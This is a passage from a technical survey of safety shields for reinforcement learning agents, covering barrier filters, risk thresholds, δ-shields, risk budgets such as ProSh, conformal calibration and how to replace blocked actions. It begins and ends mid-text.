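$$\min_{d}\,Q(s,a,d)\;\ge\;\beta\big(V(s)\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a,d)$ is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state. The function $\beta$ is zero at zero, increases with its input and never exceeds that input. With $\beta(r)=0.9r$, for example, if the current state has a value of 2, the next action may not lower the value below 1.8, even under the worst disturbance. The agent therefore slows down gradually as it nears danger. If the proposed action fails the condition, the filter searches for the closest action that meets it.

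The best fallback action keeps the worst-case value at $V(s)$ or above, and $V(s)\ge\beta(V(s))$, so at least one action always passes. Any action that passes leads to a state whose value is at least $\beta(V(s))$, which is not negative, so the agent remains in the safe set and the same argument applies at the next step. This proof holds for the exact value function but not automatically for a neural network trained to approximate it.

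Finding the minimum over disturbances for every candidate action would take too long at runtime, so the filter uses the disturbance proposed by an adversary network. The adversary from the original game has learned to respond to the fallback policy and may respond badly to the other actions that the filter checks. Oh and colleagues therefore train an additional adversary that takes the proposed action as an input. They train it on actions from many saved policies from several training runs.

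They first tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. The learned safe set nearly matched the maximal one computed on a grid and was much larger than the safe sets given by two hand-designed functions. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs each under numerically computed worst-case disturbances, so the learned filter's advantage in this test was that it was less restrictive.

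The second test used a simulated Go2 and an adversary that could apply up to 50 newtons anywhere on the torso. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with a filter that thresholds the critic, and 100% with the barrier filter. The thresholding filter switched so often between the task policy and the fallback policy that the robot made little progress.

Even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The comparison probably also favours the barrier filter, because the test adversary was the same network the filter used to predict disturbances. A newly trained adversary would have been a harder test.

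### How far the worst-case claim holds

A result against a learned adversary gives only an upper limit on how safe the agent is in the worst case, because a better adversary might do more damage. Wang and colleagues' pendulum tournament shows how large the difference can be. The controller had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while an adversary applied an opposing torque. They trained three pairs of controllers and adversaries: one with MAGICS, one with only the faster adversary, and a standard pair whose networks all learned at the same rate. Each controller then played each adversary, and the table gives the controllers' win rates:

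| Controller | Against MAGICS adversary | Against adversary with faster learning only | Against standard adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.25% | 80.75% |
| Faster adversary only | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Standard | 61.25% | 60.25% | 80.25% |

The standard controller lost about 20% of games against the adversary it had trained with, but about 39% against the MAGICS adversary, so testing it only against its own adversary would have understated how often it could lose. The three controllers also looked almost equally good against the standard adversary. No single adversary was the worst for every controller, since the MAGICS controller did slightly worse against the adversary with only faster learning than against its own.

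Oh and colleagues prove a limited form of robustness for their filter. If its adversary is locally optimal, an action that passes the check also passes against any adversary with similar network parameters. The guarantee doesn't cover a very different pattern of pushes, which may be the one that makes the robot fall. Oh and colleagues suggest checking the trained networks with statistical calibration or simulated games like those of a gameplay filter.

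Even a perfect adversary finds the worst disturbance only within the limits the designer sets. The Go2 that withstood more than 120 newtons had trained with at most 50, so its success above 50 was a single test result that the method does not guarantee. The limits also cover only the kinds of disturbance in the simulator, so training against an adversary that pushes the torso does not prepare the robot for a failed motor.

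The assumed limit on pushes can be too wide or too narrow. On the icy dock, pushes of 2 metres leave the truck with no safe position. If the designer assumes pushes of at most 1 metre, the truck can cancel each one, so every position counts as safe and the shield lets the truck work right up to the edge, where a single 2-metre push could knock it off.

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) adjusts the disturbance limits while the robot is running. Its filter for the Unitree Go1, an earlier robot dog, compares the robot's recent movements with a simplified model and treats the difference as a disturbance. On a slippery floor, the estimated limits widen and the filter becomes more cautious. Because the estimate comes from recent motion, it can adapt to a floor that stays slippery, but it doesn't account for a sudden push larger than anything the robot has just experienced.

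## Choosing the risk threshold

Every shield needs a rule for how much estimated risk is too much. Researchers usually try several thresholds in each environment and keep the one that works best, as Rahman and colleagues did for AdvEx-RL and Thananjeyan and colleagues did for Recovery RL.

### Reading a threshold sweep

These invented figures show a typical pattern, with 1,000 test episodes at each threshold:

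| Threshold | Episodes with a violation | Task completed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 41% | 58.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 78% | 21.4% |
| 0.10 | 1.8% | 90% | 8.2% |
| 0.20 | 6% | 91% | 3% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 84% | 1% |

Violations rise steadily as the shield becomes more permissive, but task success rises and then falls. Many episodes end before the agent reaches its goal when the shield is strict, while crashes end episodes the agent could have completed when it is loose. A threshold of 0.40 is a bad choice because 0.10 and 0.20 both produce fewer violations and more task success. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 increases task success by one percentage point but more than triples violations.

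If the operator accepts violations in at most 1% of episodes, 0.05 looks like the best choice, but the sweep hasn't yet shown that it meets this limit. Its six violations in 1,000 episodes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Picking the best of several results also favours thresholds that did well by chance, so the chosen threshold needs another test on new episodes.

Different thresholds can produce the same shield. In the earlier corridor example, where moves are deterministic and AdvEx-RL's score is $0.8^n$, no score lies between 0.410 and 0.512, so thresholds of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.50 would block the same moves. A designer can avoid redundant tests by looking at the scores the agent's actions receive and trying at most one threshold between neighboring scores.

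A sweep measures violations by letting them happen, so designers usually have to run it in a simulator. Its result also applies only to the estimator tested. Retraining a critic or changing its discount factor can give the same action a different score, and the old threshold may then be much looser or much stricter.

### Absolute and relative rules

An absolute rule blocks every action whose risk exceeds a fixed number. Jansen and colleagues argue against this for environments with chance events, because in some states every action is risky and one is merely safer than the rest. Their rule, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. With $\rho(s,a)$ as the risk of an action and $p(s)$ as the lowest risk in that state, the shield allows an action if:

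$$\delta\cdot\rho(s,a)\le p(s)$$

The designer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The shield allows risk up to $p(s)/\delta$, where $p(s)$ is the lowest risk, so $\delta=0.5$ allows up to twice that risk. Unlike with an ordinary risk threshold, raising $\delta$ makes the shield stricter. At $\delta=1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing.

Suppose a truck has three possible moves, with risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08:

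| Rule | Largest risk allowed | Move with risk 0.01 | Move with risk 0.02 | Move with risk 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of 0.05 | 0.05 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Absolute limit of 0.005 | 0.005 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Relative, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.02 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Relative, $\delta=1$ | 0.01 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

The absolute limit of 0.005 leaves the truck with no move. This cannot happen under the relative rule, because the safest move is always allowed. Jansen and colleagues also prove that their shield doesn't change the lowest achievable risk in any state, since the shield never removes the actions that achieve that risk. An operator can change $\delta$ while the agent is running, or use a different $\delta$ in especially dangerous states.

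The relative rule also has a weakness: it allows the largest increases in risk in the most dangerous states. If the safest move has a 30% risk, $\delta=0.5$ also allows a move with a 60% risk. If the safest move has a 0.01% risk, the same $\delta$ blocks a move with a 0.03% risk, though few operators would object to that move. If any move has zero risk, every positive $\delta$ blocks all moves with a risk above zero, because $\delta\cdot\rho(s,a)$ would have to be at most zero.

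This last case is common. In all four of Heck and colleagues' test environments, an agent could avoid failure completely from the start, so the δ-shield blocked every risky choice whatever the value of $\delta$, as a hard-constraint shield would. They also tested an additive version, which limits the difference from the lowest risk instead of the ratio. With a margin of 0.03, it would allow risks of up to 0.04 in the truck's state above. The additive version can allow some risk where a safe action exists, but in many of the tests it either blocked as much as the hard-constraint shield or had no effect. In a power-management task, an agent that ignored safety failed 47.9% of the time both with and without the additive shield, although the strictest limit was 1%.

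### From the risk of a step to the risk of an episode

Both kinds of rule look at one action at a time, but operators usually care about whole episodes. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%. To keep the episode's risk at 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.02%:

| Steps in an episode | Episode risk at 1% per step | Step risk for a 1% episode limit |
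|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.002% |

Real steps are not independent, and most shields estimate the risk of everything that follows an action, not just of the next step. A more general calculation uses the extra risk of each action, meaning the difference between its risk and the lowest risk available in that state. If the risk figures are exact and cover the rest of the episode, then:

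$$\Pr[\text{violation}]=p(s_0)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(\rho(s_t,a_t)-p(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The risk of the whole episode is the lowest risk at the start plus the expected sum of the extra risks.

For example, suppose a truck passes two crossings and then a final stretch, where it has an unavoidable 10% chance of crashing. At each crossing it can wait, which is safe, or cut across, which has a 10% chance of an immediate crash. A truck that always waits has a total risk of 10%. Cutting across at one crossing raises the total to $0.1+0.9\times0.1$, or 19%, so the extra risk is 9 percentage points. Cutting across at both raises it to $10+9+0.9\times9$, or 27.1%. The last term is multiplied by 0.9 because the truck has a 90% chance of surviving the first crossing and reaching the second.

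Heck and colleagues illustrate a flaw in δ-shields with an environment in which a truck comes to two crossings. If the risk limit for the episode is 20%, the truck may cut across once but not twice. At either crossing, the lowest risk is 10% and the risk of cutting across is 19%, so a shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows the truck to cut across both times and exceed the limit. Enforcing the limit would require a record of what the truck did at the first crossing, but a δ-shield uses only the current state.

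A δ-shield can also fail at a single step. Suppose the risk limit is 20% and the safest first action has a risk of exactly 20%. With $\delta=0.5$, the shield would allow an action with a risk of 28%, and the agent could not bring the total risk back within the limit afterwards. In another environment, the safest action has no risk and the only alternative has a risk of exactly 20%. Every policy there meets the limit, but the shield still blocks the alternative. Heck and colleagues prove that for any $\delta$ and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, each mistake occurs in some environment.

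An additive rule can guarantee an episode limit if the margin is small enough. With $T$ steps and a limit of $\varepsilon$, a margin of $(\varepsilon-p(s_0))/T$ keeps the sum of the extra risks within the limit. But this divides the allowance equally among all steps, regardless of where extra risk is useful. At the two crossings, each decision would be allowed 5 percentage points of extra risk. Cutting across adds 9, so the shield would block it both times, even though doing it once is acceptable.

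### What a shield with memory can and cannot achieve

Taking the past into account solves the problem of the two crossings, but not the problem in Heck and colleagues' earlier example, where chance sends the agent left or right and the limit on failure is 50%. Their proof that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive also works for other limits. For a limit of 1%, the example can be changed so that the agent faces this situation in only 2% of episodes and all the others end safely. A shield therefore has to rely on an assumption about how the agent would have behaved on the paths it did not take.

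Heck and colleagues propose an optimistic and a pessimistic shield, which make opposite assumptions. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk of the agent's choices so far:

$$\sum_{k}P_k\,\big(\rho(s_k,a_k)-p(s_k)\big)$$

$P_k$ is the probability of reaching the agent's $k$-th state along the path it took. The shield allows a choice as long as this sum does not exceed the episode limit minus the lowest risk at the start. At the crossings, this leaves 10 percentage points. Cutting across at the first crossing uses 9, and a second cut would raise the total to 17.1, so the shield blocks it.

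The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other paths, and makes it earn the right to take risks. The most reckless truck has a risk of 27.1%, so a truck must first show that its choices have lowered this worst case by at least 7.1 points. Waiting at the first crossing lowers it by 8.1, after which the shield lets the truck cut across at the second. For trucks that don't choose at random, the shields compare as follows:

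| Shield | Cut across at first crossing only | Cut across at second only | Cut across at both | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-shield, $\delta=0.5$ | allowed | allowed | allowed | 27.1% |
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | blocked | 19% |
| Pessimistic | blocked | allowed | blocked | 19% |
| Safest actions only | blocked | blocked | blocked | 10% |

The optimistic shield meets the limit here because the truck's path never divides. In the left-or-right example, it permits a policy that fails every time. An agent that arrives on the left and chooses certain failure uses exactly 50 percentage points of risk, which the shield allows, and the same is true on the right. The pessimistic shield blocks failure on both sides, although allowing it on one side would still meet the limit.

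Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only a weak form of safety, in which the agent's choices along any one path are always consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the agent meets the limit, and it interferes only while the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy.

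### Saturated shields

What Heck and colleagues call a saturated shield lies between these two. It guarantees the limit and cannot allow any additional policy without breaking that guarantee. The left-or-right example has many saturated shields. One allows a failure probability of up to 100% on the left and none on the right, another does the reverse, and a third allows up to 50% on each side. Each uses the full limit but divides it differently, so the designer has to choose among them.

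Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no method for computing one directly. Instead, they build shields that move towards saturation:

1. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. It takes a choice that the agent wanted to make, along with everything that happened before it, from a log of past runs.
3. It calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed this choice.
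4. If that risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on. Otherwise, it continues to block it.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for the rest of the log.

If an unimportant risky choice comes before a more useful one in the log, it can use up the allowance that the later one needs. Filtering the log beforehand can help.

The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must change the shield only between episodes. Suppose it updated the shield at every step in the left-or-right example. If the agent arrived on the left, the program would find failure there acceptable and allow it at once, and it would do the same if the agent arrived on the right. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but the agent would fail in every case. Updating between episodes avoids this because whichever side the agent reaches first uses up the allowance for both.

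The experiments covered a small corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and the power-management task. An agent that ignored safety, a cautious agent and a random one each ran for episodes of 50 steps. These are the results for the smaller drone grid with the agent that ignored safety and a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
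| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive | 24.0% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% |
| Built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The results for the optimistic shield and the shield built while running come from simulation, which explains why the optimistic shield appears slightly worse than no shield. On the larger drone grid, however, the optimistic shield reduced the failure rate from 91.2% to 58.6%, still far above the limit. In every test, the pessimistic shield was almost identical to one that allows only the safest actions. Only the constructed shields kept to the limit while allowing substantially more than the safest actions.

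Shields built from a log were not always the most permissive safe choice. With the cautious drone agent and a limit of 20%, the additive shield allowed every choice and the agent failed 1.4% of the time, while the log-based shield allowed 85.5% of choices. The cautious agent needed no shield to meet this limit, but the log-based shield was built without that information.

A shield without memory can sometimes do better because it learns faster. Once it allows an action in a state, it allows that action however the agent got there, whereas a shield with full memory has to approve the action separately for each history. In the power-management task with the random agent and a limit of 20%, the shield without memory allowed every choice, while the one with memory allowed 84.1%.

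The constructed shields need a lot of data and a complete model of the environment. The researchers used a million steps for each log, although most shields for the 20% limit came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. The shields were fast enough on these small grids, where even the slowest handled more than 700 decisions per second. In a continuous environment, an agent would almost never repeat exactly the same history, so approving histories one by one would not work without some way to group them.

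### Risk budgets carried in the state

A shield can also include the remaining risk allowance in the agent's state. The robust shielding method described earlier does this with a model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a learned critic. Its method, Probabilistic Shielding via Risk Augmentation (ProSh), limits the expected total cost of an episode rather than the probability of a violation.

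The critic $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the lowest expected cost that the agent could achieve after taking action $a$. In each state, the agent has a budget $x$ and proposes a probability and a budget $y_a$ for each action. The shield checks that every $y_a$ is at least $Q_b(s,a)$ and that the average $y_a$ is at most $x$.

If the average is too high, the shield doesn't simply block the proposal. It mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, using just enough probability to bring the average down to $x$. With $\bar y$ as the average of the proposed budgets and $q$ as the estimated cost of the safest action, the probability it gives the safest action is:

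$$\lambda=\frac{\bar y-x}{\bar y-q}$$

Suppose a truck can take a shortcut with a cost of 1 or a detour with a cost of 0, and its budget for expected cost is 0.5. If it always proposes the shortcut, the shield sends it on the detour with probability $\lambda=(1-0.5)/(1-0)=0.5$. A shield that could only allow or block the shortcut would have to block it. ProSh gets more reward from the same budget, but half the episodes still have a cost of 1. The method therefore suits constraints on averages better than harms that must never happen.

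After the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and the program updates the budget. Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, a shorter account of the method, give the rule as:

$$\gamma x'=y-Q_b(s,a)+\gamma Q_b(s')$$

where $Q_b(s')$ is the lowest estimated cost from the new state. In other words, each next state receives what it needs at minimum plus whatever the agent did not need for the action. Without discounting, suppose an action has an estimated minimum cost of 0.04 and a budget of 0.10. It leads to an empty corridor with a 90% chance, where the minimum cost is 0.02, and to a busy one with a 10% chance, where it is 0.22. The unused 0.06 is added in both cases, so the new budget is 0.08 in the empty corridor and 0.28 in the busy one. The average is still 0.10.

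This avoids the optimistic shield's mistake. In the left-or-right example, the agent would arrive on either side with a budget of 0.5 and could fail at most half the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at or below 50%. But it could not save its budget for the side where taking a risk brings more reward. This may be why Hamel-de le Court and colleagues prove near-optimal reward only for environments without chance events. They suggest learning a function that estimates where risk is most worthwhile.

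The budget is only as accurate as the critic. Let $\Delta_b$ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. If the starting budget $x_0$ is at least the estimated minimum cost, then the expected discounted cost $C$ satisfies:

$$C\le x_0+\frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound divides by $1-\gamma$ because errors can add up over the whole episode. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. That may be acceptable if the cost limit is 10, but it makes the bound uninformative for a probability, which can't exceed 1. Reducing the extra term to 0.01 would require all the critic's estimates to be accurate to within 0.00005.

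A designer who knew $\Delta_b$ could subtract the extra term from the limit and start each episode with the smaller budget. ProSh's training procedure includes such a margin. But measuring $\Delta_b$ requires knowing the true minimum cost in every state, which the critic can only estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point to conditions under which the error shrinks towards zero, such as exact learning in a small environment with enough exploration, but an operator can't use them to calculate the error of a particular trained network.

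The implementation reduces the error in two ways. In some episodes the safest policy takes over partway through, so the critic gets data from the policy whose cost it has to predict. The implementation also trains two critics and combines the lower estimate with the average of the two. The standard version of the underlying algorithm uses only the lower estimate, which would make actions look safer than they are.

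The researchers compared ProSh with five other methods on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with three training runs each. In two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh's average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary, the average cost stayed below the limit after a short initial period. Two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal were harder, and variation between runs sometimes took the cost above the limit. Only one other method, PPO-Saute, was about as safe, and it usually earned less reward. The results suggest that ProSh often performs much better than its bound guarantees, although three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

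### Calibrating with conformal prediction

The bound for ProSh depends on the risk estimator's largest error anywhere, which nobody can measure. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, replaces that maximum with an error size that new cases will rarely exceed. It works with any predictor, but the margin is wider for less accurate ones.

Suppose a shield predicts where a truck will stop. The designer collects 99 new cases that played no part in training, measures the prediction error in each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 0.4 metres, the shield adds 0.4 metres to its safety distance. When the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than 0.4 metres. In general, with $n$ cases and an acceptable error rate of $\alpha$, the margin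 is the error at position:

$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Coverage is the share of new cases in which the truth falls within the margin. With 99 calibration cases, the method can support at most 99% coverage, and 99.9% coverage requires at least 999.

The same idea can set the threshold of a safety critic directly. The designer collects actions known to have led to failure and sorts their risk scores. If there are 199 such actions and the threshold is the 10th-lowest score, a new failing action has at most a $10/200$, or 5%, chance of scoring below it and getting past the shield. This limits the share of dangerous actions that the shield misses, but not the share of episodes with a violation, which also depends on how often the agent proposes such actions.

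*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction when the shield cannot observe properties such as the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. The method infers these properties from the robot's recent movements and predicts how close the robot will come to obstacles. Conformal prediction accounts for the uncertainty in these predictions, so the shield takes into account a margin of error as well as the predicted position.

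*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the agent's perception instead. A network interprets camera images and outputs a set of possible states, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. In the cold-store example, suppose the truck is on its first step in the store and the camera image leaves it unclear whether the truck is in cell 3 or cell 4. Staying put is allowed in cell 3 but not in cell 4, so the shield allows only a move to the left. The paper's case study is a system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

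Coverage is an average over all conditions in the calibration data. If a camera's set contains the true state 99% of the time in clear air and 59% of the time in fog, and a tenth of all cases are foggy, the overall coverage is 95%. An agent that spends a whole episode in fog has only 59% coverage. Calibrating separately for fog would fix this if there are enough foggy cases and the shield can recognise fog.

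The guarantee lapses when new cases no longer resemble the calibration data. A worn tyre or a dirty lens can cause this, and so can the shield itself. If the designer collects the data without a shield and then switches it on, the agent will visit different states, where the errors may be larger. An adversary is worse because it looks for the cases where the predictions are wrong. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the margin after too many misses and narrow it after too few. They can keep the long-run share of misses near its target even when conditions change, but only by reacting to misses that have already happened.

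Coverage also has to hold over a whole episode, not only at each step. With 95% coverage at each of 50 steps, an episode contains up to 2.5 misses on average. To keep the chance of any miss in an episode below 5%, each step would need 99.9% coverage. A simpler solution is to calibrate on whole episodes by recording the largest error in each of 99 episodes and using the 95th-smallest of these as the margin. This margin covers every step of a new episode with a probability of at least 95%. With either method, a miss is not necessarily a violation, and a shield that allows some risk can have violations without a miss.

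### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. **Write the limit for a whole episode.** State the highest acceptable probability of a violation and the maximum number of steps. If the constraint is an average cost, state the cost budget instead.
2. **Check what the estimator's score means.** Find out how far ahead it looks, how strongly it discounts later failures and which behaviour it assumes after the action. If the score is not a probability, as in AdvEx-RL, don't derive the threshold from the limit. Use a sweep or calibrate the score on known failures.
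3. **Look at the lowest risk in typical states.** If it is often zero, a relative rule will block every risky action, so use an absolute or additive rule. If it varies widely, check that an absolute rule leaves at least one action in dangerous states.
4. **Calculate a starting value.** For an additive rule, subtract the lowest risk at the start from the limit and divide by the number of steps. If this is too strict because the agent needs to take a few larger risks, use a shield that carries a budget.
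5. **Allow for errors in the estimates.** Calibrate on new episodes, preferably recorded with the shield switched on, and add the resulting margin. Repeat this if the shield's behaviour changes noticeably.
6. **Run a sweep around the starting value.** Include a run without a shield and one that allows only the safest actions. At each threshold, count the episodes with a violation, those that complete the task and those that run out of time.
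7. **Choose by the upper end of the uncertainty range.** Among the thresholds whose violation rate is below the limit even at that end, take the one with the highest task success. For a 1% limit, this requires about 300 episodes without a single violation, or more if there are any.
8. **Test the chosen threshold on new episodes.** Repeat the procedure after any change to the estimator, the fallback policy or the environment. A new task policy also calls for a new test, because it may propose risky actions more often.

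## Replacing blocked actions and training the task policy behind a shield

When a shield blocks an action, the agent needs a replacement for that step. The replacement affects how well the agent does its task, and what the agent records about the event affects what it learns.

### Rules for a short list of actions

Suppose a truck at a crossing has three moves. Its task policy drives straight on with a probability of 60%, turns left with 30% and waits with 10%. The moves have risks of 12%, 4% and 1%, and the threshold is 5%, so the shield blocks driving straight on. Masking sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and renormalises the rest, which means scaling them up so that they add up to 1 again:

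$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m(a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}m(b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

Here $m(a)$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one. Turning left gets $0.3/(0.3+0.1)$, or 75%, and waiting gets 25%. Other rules lead to different behaviour from the same policy:

| Rule | Straight on | Left | Wait | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Mask and renormalise | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
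| Resample until an action passes | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Replace with the lowest-risk action | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Hand over to a fallback policy that reverses | 0% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Masking suits agents with a short list of actions, because the shield can check them all. The learning algorithm has to use the masked probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, compares an action's new probability with its old one. If it stored the unmasked 30% for the left turn and later calculated the masked 75%, it would get a ratio of 2.5 even if the policy hadn't changed.

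Resampling gives the same probabilities without a complete list of actions, so it also works for continuous actions such as steering angles. Here it takes 2.5 draws on average. If only 1% of the policy's proposals were acceptable, it would take 100 draws on average, with a 37% chance of finding no acceptable action in the first 100.

Taking the lowest-risk action ignores the task, so it works best as a last resort. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses it when every action's risk exceeds an absolute threshold.

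Handing over to a fallback policy suits machines that already have a trusted controller. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses this method for a pendulum that must stay within 1 radian of upright, with a fallback controller that pushes the pendulum back in proportion to its tilt. Like a gameplay filter, the shield first simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback controller, for up to 100 steps.

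### The smallest sufficient correction

With continuous actions, a shield can also change the proposed action just enough to make it acceptable. Control barrier function filters do this by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot s=F(s)+G(s)a$, where $F$ describes how the machine moves by itself and $G$ the effect of the action. The barrier function $h(s)$ is at least zero in the safe set. The filter then solves:

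$$\min_{a}\;\|a-a_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(s)^{\top}\big(F(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ge-\kappa\,h(s)$$

The left-hand side of the constraint is the rate at which $h$ changes. The constraint lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero. The problem is a quadratic programme, because the objective is quadratic in the action and the constraint is linear, so standard software solves it quickly.

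In one dimension, the solution needs no software. Let $x$ be a truck's distance from the edge of a loading dock and let the action $a$ be its speed towards the edge, so $\dot x=-a$. With $h=x$, the constraint becomes $a\le\kappa x$, and the closest acceptable speed is:

$$a=\min\{a_{\text{task}},\,\kappa x\}$$

If the task policy always proposes 2 metres per second and $\kappa$ is 0.5 per second, the filter produces these speeds:

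| Distance from edge | Highest speed allowed | Speed carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

A real truck can't change its speed instantly. If the action is its acceleration, $h=x$ no longer works, because the rate of change of $x$ depends only on the current speed $v$ and the action drops out of the constraint. The barrier function has to include the stopping distance. For brakes that can slow the truck by up to 1 metre per second every second, a suitable choice is $h=x-v^2/2$, which gives:

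$$a\le-1+\frac{\kappa h}{v}$$

At 2 metres per second, the truck needs 2 metres to stop. The barrier filter starts to slow it 6 metres from the edge and requires half braking at 4 metres and full braking at 2 metres. A shield that switches to a fallback controller could leave the truck alone until it was 2 metres from the edge and then brake fully. The barrier filter makes smaller corrections but starts earlier. The filter's optimisation problem can also have no solution, for example if the brakes are too weak or several constraints conflict.

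### Correcting footsteps by search

For a walking robot, the effect of an action changes abruptly whenever a foot touches something, so a filter can't rely on one simple formula for the constraint. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, search for a correction by simulation instead. Their task policy takes a target position for each foot of a Unitree Go2 and turns these targets into joint movements. The filter changes only the targets:

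1. It simulates the planned footsteps with a full physics model. If the simulation shows no collision, the plan goes to the task policy unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it generates 512 random variations of the next five footsteps and moves any target that lies on an obstacle to a nearby free spot.
3. It simulates every variation and scores it on task reward, distance between the feet and the obstacles, and collisions of any part of the body. A learned value function estimates the reward after the fifth footstep.
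4. It averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and repeats the search from that average, usually for three rounds in total.

The search runs about three times a second, while the task policy moves the joints 50 times a second using the latest available targets. This division gives the filter time for long simulations, but the robot keeps moving while it searches. The table shows the effect for one version of the search, averaged over ten simulation runs:

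| Rounds of search | Time per search | Planning steps with a violation | Time steps touching an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

Six rounds produced the safest plans and the most collisions, because the plans were out of date by the time the robot followed them.

Compared with two filters that modelled the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, the filter reduced collisions more and stayed closer to the original footsteps. Most of the remaining collisions happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds or when the task policy took an extra step, neither of which the filter controls. Shirwatkar and colleagues report that all their runs on a real robot succeeded, with obstacle positions known in advance and the search running on an external computer. The method does not guarantee safety, because the search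 may miss a safe plan even if one exists.

### What to record after an intervention

All these rules create the same problem for learning: the task policy proposed one action and the environment responded to another. Suppose driving straight on at a crossing would cause a collision worth −100 points, while turning left delivers the package for 10. The shield replaces every attempt to drive straight on with a left turn. The value the agent learns for driving straight on then depends on what it stores:

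| What the agent stores | Learned value of straight on | Learned value of left |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action and the outcome | 10 | 10 |
| Executed action and the outcome | stays at its starting value | 10 |
| Proposed action, the outcome and a penalty of 20 | −10 | 10 |
| Executed action with its outcome, and proposed action with a simulated outcome | −100 | 10 |

If the agent stores the proposed action with the outcome of the left turn, it learns that the proposed action is as good as turning left. This is correct while the shield is on, because both lead to a left turn, but badly wrong once the shield is off. It can also cause harm even while the shield is on if the shield covers only some crossings, because a neural network may apply the false value to similar crossings that the shield doesn't protect.

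Storing the executed action avoids the false value, but the agent learns nothing about the blocked action. If the blocked action starts with a value of 0 and every other action has a negative value, for example because the agent loses a point at each step, the agent will keep proposing the blocked one. The method also conflicts with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the recorded actions came from the policy they are updating. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions chosen by another controller.

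A penalty makes the blocked move look worse than the left turn, although the size of the penalty is unrelated to the harm the shield prevented. Storing both actions gives the most information but requires a model that can predict the outcome of the blocked action. A shield that simulates proposed actions already has such a model. Hamilton and colleagues describe storing both actions but do not test it.

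### Early evidence on dependence

In 2022, three groups studied what happens when an agent trained with a shield has to act without one. Hamilton and colleagues ran the broadest test, training 880 agents with PPO or SAC to balance the pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They used ten random seeds for each combination of settings and ran each finished policy 100 times with the shield and 100 times without. In the docking tasks, the shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

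These are the results for PPO agents in the two-dimensional docking task, with a filter that switches to a fallback controller at the edge of a predefined safe set:

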